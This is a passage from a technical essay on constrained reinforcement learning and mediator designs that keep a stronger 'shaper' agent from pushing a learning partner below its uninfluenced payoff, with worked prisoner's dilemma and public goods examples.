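The shaper usually has the most data about the learner, but it benefits from any underestimate of the learner's uninfluenced payoff. It could produce one without falsifying anything. With the two learners above, it could choose learner A's rule, which fits every recorded move, and report an uninfluenced payoff of 1. The shaper also controls what enters the record. If copying the learner's moves might reveal that the learner reciprocates, the shaper can never copy them.

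The learner's owner has the opposite incentive, since a higher estimate means a higher floor. An independent estimator would avoid both problems, but would need access to:

- the learner's actual payoffs, because its moves reveal only differences between them
- the probabilities behind the shaper's moves, which off-policy evaluation requires
- records of the learner from before the shaper arrived, or with other partners, to pin down its starting policy
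- some rounds in which the shaper must act as the baseline partner would, to separate models that otherwise fit equally well

The estimator could use each model to predict the learner's response to those test rounds in advance, then discard the models whose predictions were wrong. The learner's earnings in those rounds would not be the uninfluenced payoff, because the shaper has already changed how the learner plays.

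The estimator should also not share its model of the learner with the shaper. The shaper in Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's impossibility proof lacked an accurate model of the learner's payoffs and learning rule, so sharing one could make the learner easier to exploit. The shaper needs only the resulting floor. If several models remain after the tests, the estimator can use the one with the highest uninfluenced payoff to set the floor. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the floor would then be 3, and the shaper could lower it only by allowing the test rounds that might rule out learner B.

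## Training the shaper under the floor

Once an evaluator has quantified the floor, one way to enforce it is to build it into training, so that the shaper learns to pursue its own payoff only in ways that keep the learner's payoff at or above the floor. Reinforcement learning has standard tools for this, because engineers often want a robot to earn reward without exceeding some limit on damage. No published experiment appears to have used these tools to keep a shaper from pushing a learner below its uninfluenced payoff, so applying them here is an inference from related work.

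### The floor as a constraint

A *Markov decision process* models an agent that acts step by step, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process also limits quantities other than reward that add up over the steps. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem as maximising expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set thresholds. For a payoff floor, the cost is the learner's payoff with its sign reversed.

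Shaping fits this model only if the state includes the learner's policy, because two learners that have just made the same move may respond differently to the next one. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore define the state as the parameters and prompts of all the agents, although their shaper observes only a summary of past moves. If the learner's updates depend on stored experience or on its optimiser's memory, those belong in the state too. With the state defined this way, the learner's updates are part of the environment, as in M-FOS.

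Let $\phi$ be the shaper's parameters. Let $P(\phi)$ and $L(\phi)$ be the expected payoffs per round of the shaper and the learner over the whole learning period, and let $F$ be the floor, with any tolerance already subtracted. The problem is

$$\max_\phi \; P(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\phi) \geq F .$$

The usual method combines the two parts in a *Lagrangian*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\lambda) \;=\; P(\phi) + \lambda\,\bigl[L(\phi) - F\bigr], \qquad \lambda \geq 0,$$

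where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight that training puts on the learner's payoff. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and $\lambda$ to lower it. When the learner is below the floor, the bracket is negative, so a larger $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$. With a step size $\alpha$ and a measured payoff $\hat L$, the update is

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(F - \hat L)\bigr\}.$$

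Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint. It rises while the learner is below the floor and drops when the learner is above it.

For any given $\lambda$, the shaper faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each round pays its own reward plus $\lambda$ times the learner's. A meta-learning shaper of the ShapeLLM kind, which updates only after watching a learner through a whole trial, therefore needs few changes:

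```
F   <- average payoff of learner copies trained with the baseline
       partner, minus the tolerance      (computed once, then frozen)
phi <- initial shaper parameters
lam <- initial multiplier

repeat until training ends:
    for each of M parallel trials:
        theta <- saved starting state of the learner
        for episode = 1 to N:
            play the episode with shaper phi and learner theta
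            record both players' rewards in every round
            theta <- learner's own update from this episode
    L_hat <- learner's average payoff per round over all M trials
    phi   <- policy-gradient step on (shaper reward + lam * learner reward)
    lam   <- max(0, lam + alpha * (F - L_hat))
```

The trainer needs access to the learner's payoffs as well as its moves. Each shaper update also requires $M$ complete learning histories, which is practical with copies of a small program but not with human customers.

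### Keeping the baseline out of the shaper's gradient

Differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to the shaper's parameters gives

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} \;=\; \nabla_\phi P + \lambda \nabla_\phi L - \lambda \nabla_\phi F .$$

If the evaluator fixed $F$ in advance, the last term is zero and the baseline drops out of the policy update, but it still affects the multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose the learner is earning 1.5. The multiplier falls if the floor is 1 and rises if the floor is 2, but the policy update at any given $\lambda$ is the same. A mistake in the baseline therefore can't be detected from the direction of a single policy update, only from where the multiplier settles.

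The evaluator could also run a control copy alongside each trial and subtract the copy's payoff from the reward. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average, as long as the control run does not depend on the shaper's moves or reuse the random numbers that selected them.

If $F$ depends on the shaper's policy, the last term stays, and the shaper gains $\lambda$ for every point by which it lowers the baseline. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the shaper would gain one point per round from the change of fallback described earlier, which cut the uninfluenced payoff from 3 to 1. The shaper could therefore learn this manipulation during training without anyone intending it.

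Treating the baseline as constant when differentiating, with the instruction that machine learning libraries usually call stop-gradient, is not enough here. PPO and similar algorithms never differentiate through the reward; they reinforce whatever actions came before a high total. If we subtract a baseline measured after the shaper has acted from that total, training reinforces the actions that made the baseline worse. A designer who keeps the most profitable of several training runs would also tend to select shapers that had weakened their own floor. Computing $F$ once before training, as in the first line of the pseudocode, avoids both problems.

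### A worked example with a floor of 1

Suppose the shaper has only two policies. *Exploitation* earns the shaper 3.96 and the learner 0.10, as in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation* earns each player 3. The floor is 1, which is what each player earns when both are naive learners.

If the shaper exploits a share $q$ of learners and cooperates with the rest, the average learner gets

$$0.10\,q + 3\,(1-q) \;=\; 3 - 2.90\,q .$$

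This is at least 1 as long as $q \leq 2/2.90 \approx 0.69$. The best mixture therefore exploits about 69% of the time and earns the shaper $3 + 0.96 \times 0.69 \approx 3.66$.

No value of the multiplier makes the shaper prefer that mixture to everything else. Leaving out the constant $-\lambda F$, exploitation scores $3.96 + 0.10\lambda$ and cooperation scores $3 + 3\lambda$. They tie at

$$\lambda \;=\; \frac{3.96 - 3}{3 - 0.10} \;\approx\; 0.33 .$$

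The shaper always exploits the learner below the critical value of 0.33 and always cooperates above it. At exactly 0.33, every mixture of exploiting and cooperating scores the same, including mixtures that leave the learner below the floor.

Suppose training starts at $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, and the shaper fully adopts whichever policy scores higher.

1. The shaper exploits. The learner is 0.90 below the floor, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.09.
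2. Three more updates like this bring $\lambda$ to 0.36.
3. The shaper switches to cooperation. The learner is now 2 points above the floor, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.20, to 0.16.
4. The shaper exploits for two more updates, until $\lambda$ reaches 0.34, and then switches back.

From then on the pattern repeats every 29 updates. The shaper exploits in 20 of them (69%) and cooperates in the other 9, so its average over training matches the best mixture. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, there is about a 69% chance that the final shaper exploits every learner it meets. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 0.33, but the shaper still switches between exploiting and cooperating.

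### Why the averages come out right

The average matches the best mixture because of a general result about the *duality gap*, which is the difference between the best payoff the constraint allows and the lowest value of the maximised Lagrangian over all multipliers. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. In the example, the maximised Lagrangian at the critical multiplier is 3.66, the same as the best mixture's payoff.

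Their proof relies on the fact that for any two policies, there is a third, randomised policy that visits each state and takes each action as often as a mixture of the two would. If the shaper in the example could not randomise, its best permitted policy would be cooperation at 3, and the gap would be 0.66. Neural networks only approximate the full range of policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be made small if the network is flexible enough.

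A shaper that cannot observe the learner's policy might not reproduce every mixture in this way. A simple remedy would be to give it a random number at the start of each trial, which it could use to choose whether to exploit or cooperate for the whole trial. The floor would then hold only on average over the draw, and exploited learners would still get 0.10. *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) analyzes a similar lottery in a contract problem, where the participation constraint also holds only in expectation. In that problem the agent agrees to take part before the draw, which a learner never does.

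Stricter floors weaken these results. An evaluator who could not identify the learning rule might want the floor to hold for every rule not yet ruled out. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is nonzero when a constraint must hold across a range of possible environments. A floor for each starting policy would require a separate multiplier for each, perhaps produced by a second neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a network for robot safety and reports that this approach worsens oscillation, partly because the network wrongly extends high penalties to safe situations close to dangerous ones. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to reduce the oscillation.

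### Getting one usable policy

The guarantees for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together usually apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using this mixture means storing every policy and picking one at random. The constraint then holds only in expectation over the random pick, so the chosen policy may violate it badly. They also show the final policy oscillating even in a problem with two actions and one constraint.

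Their remedy rewards the policy for staying random. In the example, add to the shaper's objective a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of its choice between the two policies. Its probability of exploiting becomes

$$q \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.96 - 2.90\lambda)/0.1}},$$

which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises instead of dropping from 1 to 0. At $\lambda \approx 0.30$ it equals 69%, and the same multiplier update now settles there. Lu and colleagues also add a penalty on the multiplier, and they prove that the final policy itself approaches the best permitted payoff and meets the constraint to within any chosen error. The cost grows quickly. With one policy update per multiplier update, halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy-gradient calculations. The proofs cover small tables of states and a simple class of policies, but not large neural networks.

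Another remedy addresses the multiplier's timing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that in simulated robots the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The standard update adds up past violations, so the multiplier is still high after violations stop and still low when they return. They added two terms, one that responds to the current violation and one that responds to its trend, which damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also has the controller estimate and cancel other disturbances to the cost.

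Damping works when the shaper changes gradually and so passes through intermediate policies where it can settle. It cannot help a shaper that jumps between two extremes, because the designer wants neither.

The multiplier can also jump. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that for a fixed policy, the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero whenever the constraint holds with slack and the largest value allowed whenever it fails. Adding $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to the quantity being minimised removes the jump by making the multiplier $\beta$ times the shortfall. But the multiplier is then positive only while there is a shortfall, so in the example, holding $\lambda$ at 0.33 with $\beta = 10$ would leave the learner permanently about 0.03 below the floor. Yu and colleagues avoid this by giving extra weight to the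 runs that score best under the current penalty, which lets the multiplier rise before the average cost crosses the limit. The designer could also train against a payoff floor slightly higher than the real one.

Sometimes no fixed choice of weights teaches an agent a policy that meets its constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem exactly, but no fixed combination of rewards makes the agent learn that policy. The paper's method instead gives the multiplier to the policy as an input and keeps updating the multiplier after training. The agent's behaviour never settles, but its long-run average meets the constraints with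 probability one.

A shaper deployed this way would repeat its cycle of 20 exploitative and 9 cooperative trials indefinitely. The proof assumes that the payoff in each stretch between multiplier updates is an unbiased sample of what the current policy would earn in the long run. That is plausible if each stretch involves a new learner, but the assumption fails if the same learner carries what it learned in one stretch into the next.

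### A fixed weight instead

A designer could avoid the oscillation by fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5. Cooperation then scores 4.50 and exploitation 4.01, so the shaper always cooperates. Every learner gets 3, training has a single stable target, and the shaper gives up 0.66 compared with the best mixture. This is a good choice if the learner is the main concern.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their simplest example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a weight below 1 on $\sin x$, the answer is $x = \pi/2$, which ignores the limit. With a weight above 1, it is $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit by far more than necessary. The correct answer lies between them, and no weight produces it. The prisoner's dilemma example has the same structure, except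 that the excess, which is waste in their example, gives the learner 2 extra points here.

Two of their other objections apply more directly. The right weight is hard to find, and it rarely works for another problem. In one case, reaching a target sparsity in a neural network took seven full training runs with different weights. A shaper choosing between two policies stops exploiting the learner only when the weight exceeds the shaper's gain from exploitation divided by the learner's loss. That ratio is 0.33 in the prisoner's dilemma but 1 in matching pennies, where the shaper gains exactly what the learner loses. A weight of 0.5 would therefore protect the learner in the prisoner's dilemma but not in matching pennies. They also argue that a fixed weight hides the requirement, because lowering the weight can look like routine tuning, whereas lowering a stated floor is a visible decision.

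A designer can combine the two approaches by first using an adaptive multiplier to find roughly where the critical weight lies. The designer then fixes the weight somewhat above that point, which makes training stable, and finishes training. The final shaper passes if new copies of the learner stay at or above the original floor when tested with it.

### The closest precedent

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called the *mediator* under constraints that resemble a payoff floor. At the start, each of the other agents either *commits*, which lets the mediator choose its moves, or plays for itself. The mediator tries to maximise the total reward of the agents that committed. The mediator and the other agents all learn at the same time.

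The mediator must satisfy two constraints on average over the groups of committed agents that form. The first, a participation constraint, is that an agent that commits must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out. The second is that an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by committing, so that no agent profits by letting the others cooperate without it.

To check these constraints, the mediator needs to know what an agent would have earned had it made the other choice. Its *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, takes the list of committed agents as an input and predicts the reward of every agent, committed or not. Ivanov and colleagues remove agent $i$ from the list and read off the new prediction. If $V_i^{\text{in}}$ and $V_i^{\text{out}}$ are the two predictions, the multiplier for the participation constraint follows

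$$\log \lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \log \lambda_i - \alpha\,\bigl[V_i^{\text{in}} - V_i^{\text{out}}\bigr].$$

Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero, but a small multiplier then changes slowly. With a shortfall of 0.90 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $\lambda$ by about 1.09, so raising it from 0.01 to 0.33 takes 39 updates, compared with four under the additive rule.

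As with a fixed baseline, $V_i^{\text{out}}$ appears in the multiplier update but not in the mediator's policy objective. Ivanov and colleagues omit it from the objective because the mediator does not choose agent $i$'s moves when $i$ stays out.

They tested the method on a public goods game. Each agent has one unit to keep or contribute. The game multiplies the contributions and divides them equally among all agents. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

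| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the unconstrained mediator contributes whenever at least two have committed. The third then gets 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. When two agents commit, the constrained mediator should contribute only 75% of the time, which lowers the outsider's payoff to 1, so staying out is no better than joining. It learned to contribute 77% of the time. These rewards are group averages, so they do not show whether each agent met its own constraint.

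Another of their games is closer to a payoff floor. Two players get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, but the second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives it 0 and the first player 5. The unconstrained mediator chooses the sacrifice because it has the highest total payoff, and the second player almost never commits. The constrained mediator learned to choose cooperation about 60% of the time and sacrifice about 40%. The second player then averages about 1.2, slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The shaper in the two-policy example could not settle on this kind of mixture.

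The difference probably comes from how the agents react. Ivanov and colleagues say the mixture in the public good game is precise because the agents exploit any deviation by the mediator. In the sacrifice game, the second player can stop committing if the mediator sacrifices it too often. A shaped learner may have no such exit, or may not learn to use it in time, and then only the multiplier restrains the shaper.

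They also varied the *commitment window*, the number of steps for which an agent hands over control. With a window of one step, commitment has to be worthwhile at every step, whereas a longer window requires this only on average. In a public good game lasting ten turns with three agents, the constrained mediator reached a reward of 0.478 with a window of one turn and 0.986 with a window of ten. In a two-step prisoner's dilemma where one player stood to lose 1 point at the first step and gain 2 at the second, that player committed at the first step about 1% of the time with the short window and 99% with the long one. A per-period floor has the same drawback as the short window, since it blocks early losses that later gains would more than make up for.

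The mediator's counterfactual payoff still reflects its influence, because it is what an agent would get by staying out now, given the policies that everyone has already learned in the mediator's presence. The mediator can also change what an outsider earns through how it treats the remaining group. In the three-agent game, it meets the second constraint by lowering the outsider's payoff from 4/3 to 1. To adapt the method to a payoff floor, a designer would replace $V_i^{\text{out}}$ with the payoff of control copies that had learned with the baseline partner from the start.

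### Making sure the floor can be met

Ivanov and colleagues note that their mediator can always satisfy its constraints by copying what the agents would have done without it. Similarly, a shaper that can imitate the baseline partner exactly gives the learner its uninfluenced payoff, and any positive tolerance then provides the slack that the duality result requires. With zero tolerance, imitation leaves no slack, so the result requires some other policy that makes the learner strictly better off.

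The cautious margins from the estimation stage can make the floor impossible to meet. In ShapeLLM's Stag Hunt, a partner that always hunts stag gives a baseline of 4, which is also the most a player can earn. If the evaluator adds 0.1 for measurement error, the floor becomes 4.1. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier then rises by at least 0.01 in every update, indefinitely. If the multiplier keeps rising after the learner's payoff has levelled off, the evaluator should check whether the floor is achievable.

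### Harm during training

In the two-policy example, the shaper exploited learners for four updates before the multiplier had any effect. Stooke and colleagues point out that proofs of convergence typically assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which means the shaper may violate the constraint many times before the penalty is large enough to stop it. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. This matters little if the learners are copies that the evaluator will delete, but if they are people or businesses, the shaper has to stay above the floor while it trains.

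*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to meet the constraint at every update. It keeps each new policy close to the old one, where a mathematical bound limits how much the expected payoffs can differ from a simple forecast. Applied to a payoff floor, each update would choose a change $\Delta$ to the shaper's parameters by solving

$$\max_\Delta \; \nabla P \cdot \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat L + \nabla L \cdot \Delta \geq F, \quad D(\Delta) \leq \delta,$$

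where $D$ measures how much the shaper's behaviour changes and $\delta$ is a small limit. A shaper could start as a copy of the baseline partner, with a tolerance, and move towards higher profit until the forecast for the learner reached the floor. There would be no multiplier lagging behind from one update to the next.

This method has a mixed record. Stooke and colleagues say it guarantees that the constraint is nearly satisfied, and cite a comparison in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, also found multiplier methods the safest overall, while CPO-type methods kept rewards high but were less safe, particularly in complex tasks. Shaping probably makes the forecast even less reliable, because a small change in the shaper's behaviour can lead the learner to a quite different long-run policy, and the effect may appear only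 after many of the learner's updates.

Recent work offers stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ensures with high probability that every policy it runs during learning meets the constraints. The method estimates reward optimistically, so that it keeps exploring, and cost pessimistically, so that it tries only policies that look safe even on an unfavourable reading of the data. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

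The basic method needs a starting policy that is known to be strictly safe and whose costs are known. If only the policy is known, the method can estimate its costs cautiously and still avoid violations. If neither is known, the method has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation during that search stays below a constant however long learning continues.

The natural starting point for a shaper is the baseline partner's policy, with the tolerance as the safety margin. The control runs would provide that policy's expected effect on the learner. The method would be hard to use as it stands, though. Li and colleagues assume a limited number of states, but a state that includes a neural network's weights has far too many possible values to list. Each of their episodes would also correspond to a learner's entire history, so halving the gap would take four times as many learners. "Zero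 violation" refers to the expected cost of each policy, so an individual learner could still end up below the floor by chance.

### Learning the constraints while steering

The methods so far assume that the trainer can measure the learner's payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar combine steering with their method for inferring payoffs, described in the previous section. Their mediator uses the preferences revealed by its payments to work out *incentive constraints*, the conditions under which no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator's recommendations. It then uses a Lagrangian to compute the recommendations that are best for itself under those constraints, steers the agents towards them with further payments, and repeats the process as its estimates improve.

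Over $T$ rounds, the mediator's shortfall from the best such outcome shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ and its average payments as $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the payments about 256 times as many. The mediator also labels each round with a *context*, and the agents must have no regret within each context and keep a separate memory for each. The mediator can then experiment in one context without affecting what the agents do in another. A shaper could not do this with a learner that carries its habits from one situation to the next.

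Incentive constraints ensure that an agent does at least as well by following a recommendation as by ignoring it, given everything else the mediator does, but the agent may still do worse than it would have without the mediator. One could add a payoff floor as a constraint in the same Lagrangian, but this would require measuring the agent's payoff levels separately, because the payments reveal only the differences between them.

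## Enforcing the floor during the interaction

A shaper that passed every test in training may still meet learners unlike the copies it trained with. A run-time safeguard intervenes during the interaction by overriding the shaper's next move, changing the outcome or compensating the learner for its losses.

### Spending only a banked surplus

*Conservative exploration* is a family of reinforcement learning methods for an agent that wants to try new behaviour without falling far behind a policy already known to work. Garcelon and colleagues start from the simplest setting, where an action has no effect on later rounds. The agent must satisfy

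$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,r(a_b) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, $a_b$ is the baseline action and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

Suppose the baseline earns 1 point per round and the tolerance is 10%. Each baseline round adds 1 to the agent's total but only 0.9 to the requirement, so the surplus grows by 0.1. After nine baseline rounds, the agent has 9 points and needs 8.1. It can then try something that earns nothing for one round, because it will still have 9 points and will need exactly 9.

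Before it acts, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of what the proposed action will earn. It plays the action only if the total would still meet the requirement, and otherwise plays the baseline.

To enforce a payoff floor, the rule applies to the shaper's actions, with the learner's payoff as the reward and the baseline partner's policy as the known policy. A supervisor would let the shaper act freely when the learner's surplus covers the worst plausible loss, and substitute the baseline partner otherwise.

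### Four ways to state the condition

Once actions have lasting effects, it is less obvious which totals to compare. Garcelon and colleagues consider four versions, and reject three.

The *long-run average* version scores each policy by the average reward it would earn if the agent followed it forever, which can be far from what the policy earns at first. A shaper whose teaching would eventually bring the learner 4 points per round would be scored at 4 from the start, even if the learner earned nothing for the first thousand rounds.

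A *realised reward* version of the condition compares what the agent actually earned with what the baseline would have earned. No algorithm can guarantee that this version holds, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the condition would become steadily looser.

Taking the *full expectation* of both sides removes luck by averaging over everything that might have happened, including the different policies the agent would have chosen after different experiences. This is essentially the floor defined in the first section. Garcelon and colleagues think it captures the problem well but reject it because the agent experiences only one run and cannot average over the others. The agent could replay itself in a simulator, but the error in the estimated total would grow with time, as described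 earlier.

They adopt a *conditional expectation* instead. It takes the policies $\mu_t = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$ that the agent actually used as given, and averages only over luck in the environment. Let $V_t(\mu_t)$ be the expected total over $t$ rounds from following those policies, and $V_t(\pi_b)$ the expected total from following the baseline policy $\pi_b$ throughout. The condition is

$$V_t(\mu_t) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,V_t(\pi_b).$$

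The agent can check this from its own data. Because the choice of policies depends on chance, the condition is guaranteed to hold only with high probability.

The last two versions can disagree. Suppose an early chance event determines the shaper's policy, which gives the learner 0.5 per round in half of all runs and 1.5 in the other half. With a baseline of 1, the full expectation is satisfied exactly. The conditional version fails in every run where the shaper chose the harsher policy, so it protects an individual learner better. The practical objection to the full expectation is weaker when an evaluator can copy the learner, since the copies supply the missing runs.

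Garcelon and colleagues added the conditional version to a standard exploration algorithm and tested it on a simulated shop with room for six items. The baseline restocking policy earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible policy 0.603. They counted violations over the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. With the constraint, the algorithm had none at any tolerance they tried. Without it, the algorithm violated the condition a significant part of the time, especially when the tolerance was small.

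### Baseline play does not restore the learner

A supervisor can stop the shaper's moves by switching back to the baseline partner, but this doesn't stop their effects. Garcelon and colleagues point out that playing the baseline may not rebuild the surplus if the agent is in a state the baseline would never have reached. In the shop this is a minor problem, because an overfull stockroom eventually sells down. It is more serious with shaping, because the bad state is the learner's own policy.

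The prisoner's dilemma learner from earlier still cooperates in 96% of rounds when a constant defector replaces the shaper. At first it earns only 0.04 per round, compared with a baseline of 1. With a 10% tolerance, each round of play that was supposed to be safe adds 0.86 to the shortfall until the learner has relearned to defect.

The surplus therefore has to cover the recovery as well as the deviation. Suppose episodes last 20 rounds, so that each baseline episode adds 2 points to the surplus. A deviation that leaves the learner with nothing for one episode creates a shortfall of 18 points, which takes nine baseline episodes to cover. Now suppose the learner needs three more episodes to recover and earns 5, 10 and 15 points in them. These fall short of the required 18 by 13, 8 and 3 points. The total shortfall is 42 points, so the supervisor should wait for 21 baseline episodes instead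 of nine.

Some learners may never recover. For tasks that continue indefinitely, the proof by Garcelon and colleagues assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, so no damage is permanent. Their bound on how often the agent has to play the baseline also depends on the longest recovery time. But two Stag Hunt players that have settled on hare can stay there forever, and no finite surplus can offset a permanent loss. The supervisor would have to veto the first deviation, or save the learner's policy beforehand and reload it if things went badly. Reloading works only for programs, and it also erases anything useful the learner has picked up since the save.

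Another weakness of a surplus is that the shaper can build one up to offset later shortfalls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring every episode to meet the threshold in expectation. Their example is a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk, however well it walked the day before. Because earlier surpluses don't count, their method mixes the baseline policy with the new one. If the baseline's expected reward is 1, the threshold is 0.9 and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 0.5, the agent could choose between the policies at random before each episode, picking the new one with 20% probability. They prove that the agent still learns at nearly the unconstrained rate.

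The proof requires every episode to start from the same state, as when someone returns the robot to its starting point. A learner carries what it learned in one episode into the next, so to apply the proof to a payoff floor, one episode would again have to cover the learner's entire history.

### A mediator that may only improve the submitted outcome

Another safeguard leaves the players' choices alone and repairs the outcome. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, describe a third party that can act for any player who allows it. In each round, every player submits a move and states whether it delegates to the mediator. Let $s$ be the submitted moves and $D$ the set of players who delegate. If at least two do, the mediator chooses new moves $s'$ by solving

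$$\max_{s'} \sum_{i \in D} u_i(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(s') \geq u_i(s) \;\text{ for } i \in D, \qquad s'_j = s_j \;\text{ for } j \notin D .$$

It raises the delegating players' total payoff as far as it can without leaving any of them worse off than they would be under the moves they submitted. It applies this constraint separately in every round, unlike the trained mediator in the previous section.

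In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players submit defection and delegate, the mediator replaces (1, 1) with (2, 2). Neither player gains by changing its submission alone, so this is an equilibrium.

With two players, delegating is never worse than making the same move without delegating, because the constraint rules out a loss if the other player also delegates, and nothing changes otherwise. McAleer and colleagues also prove that when two delegating players reach an equilibrium without randomising, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game.

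The dominance result fails with more than two players. In the three-player public goods game from the previous section, suppose everyone submits "keep". If two players delegate, the mediator makes them contribute, and the third player gains 4/3 compared with everyone keeping. If the third player also delegates, all three contribute and it gains only 1. The mediator's promise still holds because the third player is better off than if everyone kept, but it would have gained more by not delegating. The constraint also doesn't protect players outside $D$, so with three or more players the mediator can help those who delegate at an outsider's expense.

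McAleer and colleagues compared their Pareto Mediator with an older design that achieves full cooperation if every agent delegates, but otherwise has the delegating agents punish the rest. In random games, the punishing design did as well as the Pareto Mediator with two players and two actions, but progressively worse in larger games. In Cleanup, a simulation where two agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river, agents learned to always delegate to the Pareto Mediator and never to the punishing one. The Pareto Mediator raised both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards. However, the Cleanup version played a joint policy trained to maximize total reward, without explicitly checking that each agent gained.

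Their restaurant experiment tested what happens when the mediator misjudges what people want. Simulated diners chose among 300 restaurants with limited seating, and the mediator estimated their tastes from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were correct, it did nearly as well as a central planner who assigned everyone a table. In another version, each diner also had private tastes that outweighed the estimates. The mediator still achieved a higher total than diners choosing alone, and a much higher one than the planner, because diners it served badly could stop delegating.

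In that case, the diner was protected by being able to opt out, not by the constraint. Suppose the estimated values are 3 for restaurant A and 3.5 for B, but the diner's true values are 4.8 and 3.7. Moving the diner from A to B satisfies the constraint as the mediator computes it, but leaves the diner 1.1 worse off. The diner has to suffer some losses like this before learning to opt out.

The more basic problem with a payoff floor is that the mediator compares outcomes with the result of the submitted moves, which already reflect earlier influence. Suppose a shaper has taught the learner to cooperate and then defects, and both delegate to the mediator. The submitted moves give the learner 0 and the shaper 3. Every other outcome would give the shaper less, so the mediator changes nothing. The guarantee holds in every round even though the shaper exploits the learner completely. The stepwise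 baseline discussed earlier has the same flaw.

The mediator's presence can also distort the comparison. If two players know that it will turn mutual defection into 2 points for each of them, they have no reason to learn to cooperate by themselves. The mediator measures its improvement each round against a baseline of 1 point, but without it the players might have learned tit-for-tat and earned 2 anyway.

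One could replace $u_i(s)$ in the learner's constraint with an uninfluenced payoff fixed in advance. If that payoff were 1, the mediator would have to overturn the exploitative outcome, for instance by making both players cooperate. But the shaper would then get 2 instead of 3 and stop delegating. A mediator can enforce such a floor only if the shaper cannot opt out.

### Improving a game without predicting how it will be played

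A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original, however the original would have gone. This removes the need to estimate the learner's payoff without the stronger agent's influence. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example of two countries that want the same desert. Each can demand it or yield, and can send an army or only its leader. Having an army is always better than not having one, so by default both countries raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war.

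Each government leaves the decision to a representative and cannot predict what the two representatives will do. The governments agree to instruct them to choose only between demanding and yielding, in both cases without an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should resolve it in the same way, but a harmless standoff now replaces what would have been a war. Each government makes its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise a country that kept its army would win.

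The argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does), and removing such actions doesn't affect what they choose.
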